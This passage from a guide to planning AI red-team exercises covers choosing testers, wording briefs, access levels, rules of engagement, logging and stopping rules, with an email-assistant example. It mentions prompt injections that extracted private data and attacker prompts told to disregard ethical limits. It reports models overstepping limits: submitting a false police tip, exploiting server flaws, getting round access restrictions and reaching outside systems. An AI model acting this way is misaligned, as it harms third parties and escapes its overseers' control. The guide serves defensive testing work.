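Clear writing gets less attention than these other skills, but a flaw that the blue team can't understand is likely to stay in the product. OpenAI asks its outside testers to record the prompt, the answer, the category of harm and the level of risk, often with notes on how they chose that level. Google's team writes up each exercise as a narrative of the attack for the people who have to act on it. For the email assistant, "dose wrong" is a poor report. A good one would record that the clinic wrote 5.0 mg, the summary gave 50 mg, this happened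 in three of 20 runs, and a patient who followed the summary would take ten times the prescribed amount. When hiring, a team can check for this skill by asking each candidate for a one-page account of a flaw they have found.

### Where generalists and judge models need an expert

According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, judge models work well for simple tasks such as recognising hate speech or sexually explicit text. They are less reliable on questions about medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In several operations, Microsoft's team brought in subject-matter experts because neither its own staff nor a judge model could assess the answers. The paper gives no error rates for judge models.

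In chemistry and cybersecurity, how dangerous an answer sounds is a poor guide to how much it would help someone cause harm. A generalist may be alarmed by an answer that names a notorious poison, although it contains nothing beyond an encyclopaedia entry and omits every difficult step. The same person may pass over a dull paragraph about laboratory technique that solves the one problem a would-be poisoner was stuck on. In cybersecurity, a page of code that looks dangerous may not run, while a short correction to someone else's program may make it work.

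Microsoft's team wrote this in January 2025, and newer judge models know more. But Ahmad and colleagues point out that as models reason better about difficult subjects, people also need more knowledge to judge how risky an answer is. The limits may have changed since 2025, so a team could have an expert grade 100 answers without seeing the judge model's verdicts, then compare the two. If the expert and the model disagree mostly on trivial cases, the expert can move on to other work.

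Experts should join before testing starts, because they also know what to ask. A physician who does machine-learning research told Singh and colleagues that models' good results on US medical licensing exam questions don't really reflect the practice of medicine. She had also read many papers whose tasks made little sense, clearly because nobody from the field had been involved. OpenAI had scientists assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments, and what the models got wrong about laboratory safety. A generalist might have tested for weapons risks but overlooked the risk of the model giving a student unsafe instructions.

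Experts can put some of their knowledge into written guidance for other testers. For chatbots that talk to people in distress, Microsoft's red team has been working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that describe scenarios to try, give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and list the possible harms to the user by severity. A generalist can then hold most of the conversations and refer the doubtful ones to a psychologist. The generalist still needs some emotional intelligence, since a correct and polite reply to a grieving person may be cruel.

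### What experts miss

Experts may know the right answer but have little idea how people use a chatbot. An algorithm auditor told Singh and colleagues that computer security needs people with a hacker's expertise because it has to keep hackers out, whereas anyone can use a generative AI tool. She often felt that specialists like her were less representative of the people who would use such tools.

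A pharmacist testing a chatbot will probably name both drugs, spell them correctly and state the dose. The retired man from the previous section might ask whether he can take "the new tablet" with his thyroid pill, without mentioning that he has already taken it. The chatbot may answer the pharmacist's question well and his badly. The pharmacist also spots a wrong answer at once, and so may underestimate how convincing it would be to the retired man.

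Skilled attackers also find it hard to act like ordinary users. Another auditor gave Singh and colleagues the example of an image generator that draws every nurse as a white woman. This matters less if nobody asks it for pictures of nurses, and a red team can't tell from its own prompts whether people do. He wanted researchers to also study real users after launch.

It is practical for a small team to divide the work. A few people who resemble the product's users can write the questions in their own words, leaving out what they normally would, and the expert can grade the answers. This also saves money because the expert doesn't spend time writing prompts.

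### Languages and cultures

Microsoft's red team tested the company's Phi-3.5 language models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Microsoft had done the models' post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, only in English. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* reports that the models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks still carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. This suggests that teams that can't test everything can learn something about other major languages from English results. But the paper gives no figures, so it's unclear how much protection the models lost in each language.

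All four languages also have a lot of online text for a model to learn from. Microsoft's team says further work is needed to find out whether the pattern holds for "low-resource" languages, which have much less. Another operation in the same paper gives some reason to doubt that it does. The testers began with prompt injections in a low-resource language, which revealed the names of functions inside the product, and they went on to extract private user data. The paper doesn't say whether the same injections would have failed in English, but a team that tests only in English would not have tried them.

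Translating the English tests into more languages would solve only part of the problem, because what counts as harmful differs between places. Singh and colleagues describe a challenge in which participants looked for innocent-looking prompts that made image generators produce unsafe images. One prompt asked for people eating fried chicken and watermelon, and the images showed racist stereotypes of Black people. A tester who didn't know this American stereotype might have seen nothing wrong with them. Every country has its own stereotypes, and an American tester would miss most of them.

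Local knowledge also helps testers find gaps in a model's knowledge. A student from a small town in India asked a model about her town and got only a general answer. At an event in Greenwood, a district of Tulsa, a model could not answer a participant's questions about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighbourhood in Georgia that now lies under a reservoir. These are small failures, but a tester from elsewhere wouldn't have thought to ask the questions and couldn't have told a true answer from an invented one.

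Red teams have often lacked this range. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods, notes that in earlier studies most red-teamers were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and that most red teaming was done in English. It also cites research in which people's race, gender and region influenced whether they judged a text objectionable. A team of similar people may therefore fail to provoke a harm or to recognise it when it appears.

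In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people who are targets of stereotypes had about 45 minutes each to draw harmful output from a language model. They made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded, 14 were ambiguous and 16 failed. Their prompts averaged 17 words, and a typical attempt took nearly seven exchanges. These figures suggest that such testers can be productive in under an hour, but they include no comparison group, so they don't show that other people would have done worse. The participants also found the work demanding.

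No single tester can represent a whole culture. If the team can afford only two Spanish speakers, a young woman from Mexico City and an older man from rural Spain will probably notice more problems between them than two colleagues from the same Madrid office.

### How much individual testers differ

Some of the clearest figures on individual testers come from conventional security. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals attack a university's computer science networks of about 8,000 machines. Each was paid $2,000 and asked to work for at least ten hours. Together they found 49 different flaws. The two most successful found 13 each, and the least successful found three.

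Skill explains only part of this. Most of the professionals found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. The top two people together found at most 26 of the 49 flaws, so a company that hired only them would have missed at least 23 that others in the group found. By Lin and colleagues' scores, one of the two found flaws that were much harder to detect and exploit, while the other found more serious ones. Active time, which the researchers measured by typing, did not correlate with success.

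Ten people on one network is a small sample, and the network was so large that the testers could easily look in different places. Testers of a small chatbot might find more of the same problems. Still, the result agrees with that of the prompt injection contest in the first section, where a few skilled participants had an outsized influence.

Figures on activity are easier to collect but less useful. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes an exercise in which crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. About 15% of the participants made about 80% of the attacks, but they may have been the most talented or just the fastest. Singh and colleagues note that some of these workers wrote one template for an insult and swapped words in it without considering whether the result was useful.

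Neither a CV nor hours worked predicts very well how much a tester will find, so a team could pay five or six candidates to spend a day testing an old version of its product with known flaws. It should look at what each person found that the others didn't. The second-longest list may add nothing to the longest, while a candidate with only three findings may have looked where nobody else did.

### Insiders, contractors, crowdworkers and the public

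A company can employ its own testers, contract experts, pay crowdworkers by the task or open the exercise to the public. The table compares these groups based on interviews, companies' own accounts and some inference, not on a trial in which all four tested the same product.

| Who tests | What they tend to find | What they cost | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Flaws that depend on how the system is built, including in secret products | Salaries all year | Harms in fields, languages and communities that nobody on the staff knows |
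| Contracted experts | Wrong or dangerous answers that only a professional would recognise | High fees, plus contracts and arrangements for access | Failures that begin with an ordinary user's vague question |
| Crowdworkers | Many examples of offensive or plainly harmful output | Little per attempt, but more work to sort the results | Attacks that take patience or special knowledge |
| The public | A wide range of everyday and local failures | Events or prizes, and staff to read the submissions | Depth on any one harm, and flaws in unreleased products |

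Insiders usually test first. Ahmad and colleagues recommend using them early, so that they can suggest where outsiders should look. They also recommend using insiders when trade secrets or legal limits make it impractical to let anyone else in. But insiders can miss problems because they are close to the developers.

OpenAI chooses outside testers to suit the product. For GPT-4, it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to act autonomously and seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, experience of misinformation and biased images mattered more. The company also considers age, gender, education, location and language, and OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) adds knowledge of regional politics. The testers may be individuals, academic groups or specialist firms. Variety among them can have unplanned benefits. For example, the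 range of voices and accents among GPT-4o's testers helped OpenAI build tests of whether the model worked equally well for different speakers.

Contracted experts are expensive, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that smaller organisations may not be able to use them at scale. Lin and colleagues put the going rate for a professional penetration tester, someone who breaks into systems with the owner's permission, at $60 an hour. Outside testers who do research or run businesses also see a new model before their competitors do, an advantage that Ahmad and colleagues regard as a fairness problem.

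Confidentiality agreements can discourage contractors from reporting safety issues, and companies may not notice. Some contractors told Singh and colleagues that they had avoided raising a safety issue with the company that hired them, because they might later want to speak or write about it publicly and feared breaking the agreement. A narrower agreement that protects the unreleased product but lets people discuss general problems they already knew about would probably remove some of the incentive to keep quiet.

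Crowdworkers cost less and are easier to find, but interviewees in the same study worried about quality, because people paid by the task want to finish quickly. Singh and colleagues describe low pay and large differences in rates between countries, and conclude that shortcuts become inevitable when people are trying to live on such work. A company that pays by the hour, or for findings that add something new, should get fewer submissions that just reword the same insult.

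Public events come closest to ordinary use, but they usually take place after a product is released. Singh and colleagues report that they produce breadth but not depth. They are also useful because people who have just made a chatbot talk nonsense may trust it less afterwards. A participant at an event in Greenwood put most people's skill at "level zero to level one" and thought it had given them too much too soon. A student at another event, at the hacker conference DEF CON, worried that companies were harvesting participants' data while appearing to listen to communities.

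"The public" can also mean skilled volunteers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 people to test a defence against jailbreaks, though not all of them took part. Applicants described themselves as newcomers, hobbyists or full-time bug-bounty hunters, who make a living from the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws. Most had jailbroken models before. An exercise like this can test a system in much more depth than an afternoon at a community college, but it will reveal less about ordinary users.

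In July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, the company has made gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents, with no conditions on what they study. It is also building a network of specialists in particular attacks, languages and regions who can join its red-teaming operations directly. Although Microsoft has one of the longest-established AI red teams, the announcement says outside expertise is essential in many cases.

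The gifts are modest. The University of Washington received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026), and NYU (2026) announced the same amount. If all 18 laboratories received that much, the total would be $450,000. The gifts have no conditions, which protects the researchers' independence but also means Microsoft hasn't bought a test of any particular product. The network of specialists is more likely than the gifts to affect what Microsoft's red team finds, but the announcement doesn't say how many people have joined or what they have discovered.

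### Two staffing choices

The figures in both of these examples are invented, apart from the penetration tester's hourly rate.

The company behind the email assistant can spare two engineers for a total of ten working days and has $4,000 for outside help. One engineer has worked in web security. Neither knows any medicine, and a third of the customers write in Spanish. The security engineer spends six days on the mail leak and the hidden deadline, and the other engineer spends four days on the garbled dose.

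For that test they hire a pharmacist for two days at $100 an hour, or $1,600. The pharmacist spends the first morning writing realistic messages from a clinic and listing the mistakes that would hurt somebody, then grades the summaries. A Spanish-speaking pharmacist does the same for another $1,600, and is a better choice than a translator, who might not notice a wrong dose. Five people who resemble the customers use the assistant for two hours each at $30 an hour, which adds $300. The remaining $500 covers eight hours of a penetration tester's time at $60 an hour. The tester looks for the mail leak without seeing the engineer's notes, because a second person may well find something different.

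The company does without a machine-learning researcher because it has already dropped the test that used a computer-generated string. It also decides against a public contest because two engineers couldn't read the entries.

A large developer about to release a general assistant in 40 languages can afford almost any expert but can't foresee most of the ways people will use it. It might keep a permanent team of 12, with four people from conventional security, three who understand how models are trained, three generalists who are good at persuasion, and two who brief outside testers and turn their notes into clear reports.

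For each of the most serious harms, such as help with biological weapons, the developer contracts three experts who work separately at first. If each has a one in five chance of noticing a particular flaw, one expert would miss it 80% of the time, and all three would miss it about 51% of the time. The second figure assumes that their chances are independent, so experts from different institutions are a better choice than three colleagues who share the same habits.

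The developer can't test 40 languages equally well. For Dutch, it might translate the English tests and have two native speakers check the results. For Amharic, which has far less text online, it would pay people in Ethiopia to write their own tests, starting with the harms that matter most there. After the release, it could run a public contest to look for uses that nobody had imagined. It should budget for people to read the reports before it announces the prizes. If 400 participants send ten reports each and one person can assess 50 a day, reading them all will take that person 80 working days.

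## Instructions, access and rules for an exercise

The email assistant's company has now found its testers: two engineers, two pharmacists, a penetration tester and five people who resemble its customers. Before they start, the company must tell them what to attempt, which version of the product to use, what to leave alone, what to record and when to stop. It must also decide how long they have and what it will pay for. Most of these choices appear in the 2024 list of questions from critics of red teaming, and researchers have since tested a few of them, including how the task is worded.

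### How wording affects what testers find

Feffer and colleagues gathered 228 published exercises and methods for their 2026 study of instructions. People carried out the attacks in 38 of them, and software did in the other 190. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. Some defined each kind of harm at length, while others let testers decide what was harmful. The exercises for people lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, and pay ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for a professional. One exercise limited each message to 30 words, so testers couldn't paste in a long fake email.

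For the experiment, the researchers took five sets of instructions that human testers had received from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A language model rewrote each set to ask for physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, which here included copyright infringement. It also varied how specific the request was. For physical harm, the broadest version gave no further detail, the middle one specified loss of life, and the narrowest also specified instructions for making a particular poison.

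This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same language model read each set, wrote 100 attack prompts from it and refined them over several rounds. The researchers used these prompts against five models whose weights are public, making 22,500 attacks in total. Some responses failed for technical reasons, leaving 20,812 to analyse. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

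| Feature of the instructions | Version | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | With | 21.7% |
| | Without | 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With | 15.1% |
| | Without | 18.7% |
| Length | Short | 18.0% |
| | Medium | 14.9% |
| | Long | 19.2% |
| Specificity | Broad | 18.3% |
| | Middle | 16.1% |
| | Narrow | 17.3% |

Examples made the largest difference in the raw figures. In the statistical analysis, which controls for the other features, length was the strongest predictor and definitions the weakest. Medium-length instructions did worst in both. Long instructions did better than short ones in the raw figures but worse after the adjustment, so the results don't show which of the two is better. One interpretation the researchers offer is that short instructions leave the attacking model free to use what it already knows and long ones give it plenty to work with, while medium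 ones restrict it without helping much.

The averages for specificity combine opposite trends. For psychological harm, the narrowest instructions had the highest success rate, 22.7%. For the other two kinds of harm, success fell as the instructions became more specific. The drop was clearest with GLM-5.2, the largest of the five target models. When the instructions named physical harm in general, 13.9% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with only about 5% when they named loss of life or the poison. Developers train models hard against requests for notorious poisons, so a team that asks only about those may get a reassuring result from a model that fails on less famous dangers.

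Feffer and colleagues also found that, in this experiment, the harm named in the instructions affected the success of attacks almost as much as the model under attack did. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by about 1.31. If 17% of attacks succeeded before either change, the first would raise that to about 20% and the second to about 21%.

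These factors describe typical differences, but particular models can differ far more. In the prompt injection contest described earlier, the odds of success were about 18 times higher against the weakest model than against the strongest. The features the researchers studied, together with the choice of harm and target, explained only about a tenth of the variation in whether an attack succeeded. The rest must depend on other things, such as what each prompt said.

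If a round of testing finds little, the team can rewrite the instructions before paying for more attacks. It should also publish the instructions, or at least describe them, alongside any success rate. Feffer and colleagues call a rate uninterpretable without its instructions. That is a little strong, but two rates reported without instructions can't be compared.

### How far to trust the result

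People may respond to a brief quite differently from software attackers, because people can get bored, worry about their pay or remember a trick from a previous job. A different judge model might also have produced different rates. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a more advanced commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target, so the patterns are less likely to have come from a quirk of one small attacking model.

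The findings on examples and definitions have a more serious weakness, because the researchers didn't assign those features at random. They assigned the harm and its specificity, but left the other features as they were in the original instructions. Only the Anthropic and UK AISI originals contained examples, and only the Meta and UK AISI originals contained definitions, so each comparison is between two texts and three others that differ in many other ways. Meta's instructions, for example, also had the 30-word limit and told testers to avoid obviously offensive wording. Either might have made the attacks weaker, whatever the effect of the definitions.

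A success rate also includes every repeat of the same trick. An example may raise the rate just because attackers make many copies of it. A red team would usually prefer fewer successes that reveal different flaws. The crowdworkers who swapped words in a template for an insult show that people copy too. Anthropic's original instructions listed some topics and then added "but please make up your own!", which is a sensible precaution. Until somebody repeats the experiment with people, a team could reasonably include two or three examples that have little in common.

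### Where to put the definition of a failure

The result for definitions seems to conflict with the usual advice to decide what counts as a violation before testing begins. If definitions make attacks less successful, perhaps the team should leave them out.

The evidence for that is weak. The difference was 3.6 percentage points and barely statistically significant (p = 0.042). It came mostly from psychological harm, where 15.5% of attacks succeeded with definitions and 22.6% without. For physical harm the rates were 13.8% and 13.3%, so definitions made almost no difference.

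The experiment also tested only whether a definition helps somebody attack, because the judge model applied the same general scoring scale whatever the attacker had read. The advice addresses a different problem, which is whether two people agree on what they have found. Without a definition, graders may disagree on half the answers, and someone who writes the definition after reading the answers can easily fit it to the result they wanted.

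Both findings and advice can be respected if the full definition goes into the guide for the people who judge, while the attackers get a goal in ordinary words and a few varied examples. This is an inference, and Feffer and colleagues did not test it. It would be easy to do, because they found that exercises with human testers usually treat judging as a separate step after the attack. For the email assistant, the brief might read:

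> Try to get a summary that would lead a patient to take the wrong medicine or the wrong amount. You might bury the dose in a long message, or send two messages that disagree. Please also try things we haven't thought of. Use only the test mailboxes. Save every message and summary, including those that turn out fine. If you see a real person's data, stop and call us.

The judging guide would be longer. Under it, a missing warning or a change to the drug, amount, unit or timing would be a failure, but a harmless change of wording wouldn't. The pharmacists need this guide to grade the summaries. The five customers probably don't, and reading it might lead them to write messages the way a pharmacist would.

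The separation makes less sense when success is a matter of fact. Someone attacking the deadline message has to know that the attack succeeds only if the assistant marks the message as read and leaves it out of the summary. Otherwise they can't tell when they have finished. Testers who grade their own conversations will also need the guide once they stop attacking. Five testers are too few to show whether seeing the definitions in advance changes what people find, but the organiser of a large public contest could find out by showing them to a random half of the participants and counting how many different failures each half finds.

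### What the public interface hides

A tester's access includes the version of the model they can use, what they can see of its workings and what the developer tells them about it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access also shows them some of what happens inside the model, such as how probable it considered each possible next word. White-box access lets them see everything inside the model and retrain it. Each level comes with more information than the one before about how the developer built and tested the model.

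Outsiders who get no access before release have to use the commercial product, often through the same interface as customers. A filter in that product can hide what the underlying model would do, as in the earlier example of questions about nerve agents. If testers had a copy of the email assistant with its filter switched off, they could see how the model itself treats a suspicious message, and the company would learn how much the assistant's safety depends on the filter.

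Usage limits can also spoil a test. Suppose a customer account allows 50 messages a day and the tester has two days. A flaw that appears in 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of never showing up in those 100 messages. The company could provide a test account without the limit at almost no cost.

Testers can learn a good deal even from black-box access if the developer is generous. Some developers let them read the model's written reasoning, which helps them tell whether the model can't do something or is declining to. Testers may also get a version without safety training, so that refusals don't hide its abilities. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces both missed dangers and false alarms, because testers have better tools and can check surprising results. Their paper reviews existing literature and practice, includes no experiment comparing levels of access, and concerns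 dangerous abilities in the most advanced models. A company testing an email assistant would usually gain more from showing testers its server logs and the developer's hidden instructions than from giving them deeper access to the model.

The objections are mostly about security. A tester could leak trade secrets, use an unrestricted model to plan a cyberattack, or unintentionally carry knowledge from one developer to a competitor. Supervising outsiders also takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries handle such risks with accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, records of who opened what, and one employee who coordinates the visit. That answer is convincing for documents and test accounts, but less so for the model's weights, since a thief needs to copy them only once.

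Another reason for caution is that real attackers rarely get such help. Results from testers who have read the developer's hidden instructions will overstate what a stranger could do. Tests with and without this help measure different things, and the email assistant's company gets both, since its penetration tester works without the engineers' notes.

### An unfinished version and a few days

Outside testers often work on a version that the public will never use. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced models, tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both examples come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, in which the blogger miclchen collected published statements about how long outsiders had with new models before release. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it,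 so exact figures are worth checking against the original documents.

Training after the test may remove a flaw that testers found, or introduce one they had no chance to find. The developer may also add last-minute filters that nobody outside the company has tested. A safe result for the tested version is therefore weak evidence about the released one. At a minimum, the agreement should name the exact version and require the company to tell testers when it changes. Testers can save their successful attacks and rerun them on the final product, which may take an afternoon but won't reveal new flaws.

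The table gives some of the periods that miclchen collected.

| Model and release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which studies biological risks | 8 days |

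Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. Among these cases, only the evaluation of GPT-5 comes close. METR received the model four weeks before release and spent three weeks evaluating it. The list leaves out tests whose length wasn't published, some of which may have been longer.

In three days, testers can run tests they have already built, but they can't do much to design one for an ability they have just noticed, or to find out whether an odd result came from the model or from a bug in their own software. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests models for deception, was short of time with Claude Opus 4.6. It received a first version on January 24, 2026, and the model was released on February 5. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount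 of time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Declining was more useful to readers than a rushed assessment would have been. A contract should let testers say publicly that they didn't have enough time.

Outsiders' access has improved in other respects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier outside evaluations. That project assessed the risks of AI used inside the companies, so it didn't have to fit into the last days before a launch. But exercises still have no agreed standard. According to the practitioner's essay *Red-teaming*, two exercises on the same model can differ completely in scope, access and timelines, which makes it hard for one team to build on another's work.

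A smaller company can avoid the worst of this by booking testers early and giving them a rough version to prepare on. The pharmacists, for example, can spend their first morning writing the test messages, which doesn't require the finished assistant, and the rest of their time on the version customers will get.

### What testers may not do

In Google's published summary of its rules of engagement, Fabian and Rosenblatt write that the company's red team may attack only systems, services and devices that its parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. The team may not bribe, coerce or threaten anyone. It may never touch real customer data, even when it finds a flaw that would give access to it. To keep the attacks realistic, the team creates synthetic accounts that it may break into.

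The rule about customer data matters most when a tester finds a flaw that exposes that data. A tester who discovers that one customer can open another's mailbox will want to open a real customer's, because that would be the best proof. The tester can prove the same flaw with two invented customers, by reading one's mail from the other's account. The company has to create those accounts before the exercise begins, because a tester who has already found the flaw may not wait for them.

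The team needs permission from each company whose systems it will attack, and should get it in writing. Several companies may be involved, because few own as much of their product as Google does. The email assistant, for example, may run on another company's model, in a third company's data centre, and connect to mailboxes that a fourth provides. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, received no replies and left those models out of their study. A product team that gets no reply will have to accept a similar gap or build a copy of the part in question.

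A list of prohibitions can't cover everything, so testers also need a general rule for unforeseen cases. The professionals who attacked a university's network in the study by Lin and colleagues could do nearly anything except destroy data or disrupt services. If they found a way to do either, they were to document it but not carry it out. They could restart a machine if an attack required it, but had to tell the university if it failed to restart. Their general rule was to stop and ask when an action seemed more likely to do harm than to provide value.

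In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, prompts for AI models acting as attackers commonly told them to disregard ethical and legal limits, because otherwise a model may refuse the job. This does little damage when the attacker can only write text to another model in a closed test. The risk is much larger if a team copies such a prompt into an agent with a web browser and a payment card.

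### Why written rules are not enough

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed a series of cases in which its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. The cases occurred during evaluations and internal use, not red-team attacks, but a red team that uses software agents faces the same danger.

In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip claiming it might have information. The model had been given a reasonable list of prohibitions, evidently written with risks in mind. It was never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions," according to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model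 Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The police site marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it to investigators. The police, who called the delay unacceptable, learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The harm was small, mostly because of the site's spam filter.

A longer list of prohibitions may not be enough for a model that treats prohibitions as obstacles. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and models that got round a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. The company calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that a model works around whatever prevents it from completing its task when it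 should stop.

Isolation helps in both situations because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting the action or on the model following instructions. If an agent can reach only copies of web pages, a form it fills in there won't reach the police. If a test needs live pages, the team can let the agent read them but block anything it tries to send. Anthropic judged that its cases had minimal effect in the world, but it still turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. However, a copied website may lack the logins, delays and odd errors that cause an agent to go wrong, so some failures will appear only on the real web.

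A team also has to check that the test environment is isolated. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports earlier and more serious incidents, in which models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Before an exercise, somebody should try to reach an outside address from inside the environment and confirm that they can't. The agreement should name the person responsible for this check, particularly when two organisations share the work.

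The models in those incidents also lacked the safeguards that come with released versions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Outside evaluators have good reasons to ask for such models, as explained above, but a developer that hands one over should insist on a more tightly closed environment for running it.

### Keeping a log and reading it

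Google's rules require a detailed record of everything that happens in an exercise. Fabian and Rosenblatt give three uses for it. Others can audit the log, which protects the live systems and the red-teamers, who can show what they did and didn't touch. The log also helps the blue team tell the exercise apart from a real attack happening at the same time. Afterwards, the two teams compare the log with what the blue team detected to see what the blue team missed.

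For an AI system, the log should also contain the exact version, the settings, any hidden instructions, the full conversation and every action the assistant took. Without them, nobody can repeat an attack that worked once in 20 tries. Testers should record failed attempts too, or the team can't calculate a success rate.

A log is of limited use if nobody reads it until something goes wrong. One of the four cybersecurity incidents took place in January 2026, and Anthropic did not discover it until August. The Next Web reports that the company had to scan roughly 481 million transcripts to find all four. No group of people could read that many, so large automated exercises need software that checks for problems as they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a tool that checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape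 from it or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. If so, the tool blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The email assistant's team, with ten testers and a few hundred conversations, can instead have an engineer read the log at the end of each day.

### When to stop

Some events should halt the whole exercise at once, such as contact with real customer data, an agent reaching the open internet or damage to a service in use. The rules should specify who can call a halt, how to reach them at night and who can allow testing to resume. Any tester should be able to stop without proving that the danger was real. If testers find a serious flaw that customers could already encounter, they should report it the same day, even if testing continues.

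Human testers are usually limited by time or money, and software by the number of attempts. PAIR, the attack method in the instruction experiment, allows at most 20 queries per attack, so an attack that would have worked on the 25th query counts as a failure. Some competitions for people gave no points for attacks that took too many turns, which encourages efficiency but discourages the long conversations in which some failures appear. Reports should state any such limit alongside the results.

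Stopping at the first success is fine if the team only wants to know whether a flaw exists, but it gives a misleading estimate of how often the flaw occurs. If an attack works 5% of the time, the first success has about a 23% chance of coming within five attempts, and a tester who stopped there would report a rate of at least 20%. To measure the rate, the tester should rerun the successful attack a fixed number of times, say 50, and count only those runs.

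Pay should match the stopping rule. If the company pays its five customers only for the failures they find, they will keep repeating whatever worked and may leave early if nothing does. The company has agreed to pay each of them for two hours, so a tester who tries 30 ordinary questions and gets 30 good summaries has done the job and should get the full $60.

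## Testing by hand and with automated tools

Once the email assistant's company has settled the testers, access and rules, it makes sense to find a few failures by hand before using software to learn how often they occur and what triggers them. Starting with attack software could give its engineers thousands of results overnight, but they would have little idea which ones mattered.

### A campaign in six steps

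The founder of Google's Content Adversarial Red Team has written a beginners' guide to red teaming for Indicator, an online publication. The guide has six steps: define the harms, build personas for testing, create a library of prompts, explore, group the failures found by type, and run an optimised attack. It covers safety, such as whether a consumer tool will help with a scam, and its author warns that security testing requires different skills and tools. The guide is therefore better suited to testing for the garbled dose than for the mail leak. In the following example, whose details and figures are invented, the email assistant's team uses the six steps for the dose test.

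The team **defined the harm** when it wrote the testers' brief, which asks for summaries that could lead a patient to take the wrong medicine or the wrong dose. "Bad medical summaries" would be too vague, because it would also cover a summary that misspells the clinic's name.

The team builds personas. One is the retired man who reads only the summaries. Another is a woman who manages her father's prescriptions and gets his clinic's messages in the same mailbox as her own. She is useful because she prompts the testers to try something new, two patients' doses side by side. A name and a hobby would make her more vivid but wouldn't change the test.

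**Creating a prompt library.** For a chatbot, a prompt library is a collection of questions. The email assistant mostly reacts to incoming messages, so its library consists of emails. A pharmacist writes 40 messages from an imaginary clinic and records the correct drug, dose and timing beside each one. Without that record, somebody would have to reread the original message each time they graded a summary.

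**Explore.** Each of the five customers tries about 30 requests. Together with the pharmacist's messages, these produce 190 summaries. One customer notices that a summary gives Monday's dose, although the clinic corrected it on Tuesday. She drops what she had planned and spends 20 minutes sending herself more corrections, whereas a script would have gone on to the next item. She also keeps brief notes, as the guide advises.

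The pharmacists mark nine of the 190 summaries as failures. In five, the assistant kept an old dose after a correction. In three, it lost a decimal point, and in one, it left out an instruction to stop taking the drug if a rash appeared. All nine could hurt somebody in much the same way, but they probably need different repairs, so the team groups them by apparent cause, which at this stage is a guess.

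The team runs a focused attack on the old-dose failure by varying three conditions. The correction comes in the same email or in a separate reply, the messages are in English or Spanish, and they are short or long. The engineer runs each of the eight combinations 25 times. The assistant gets the dose wrong in two of the 100 runs where the correction is in the same email, and in 31 of the 100 where it comes separately. Language and length make hardly any difference.

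The blue team now knows to look at how the assistant handles a series of related messages. The earlier result of nine failures in 190 summaries, less than 5%, did not show that the assistant failed almost a third of the time in one ordinary situation.

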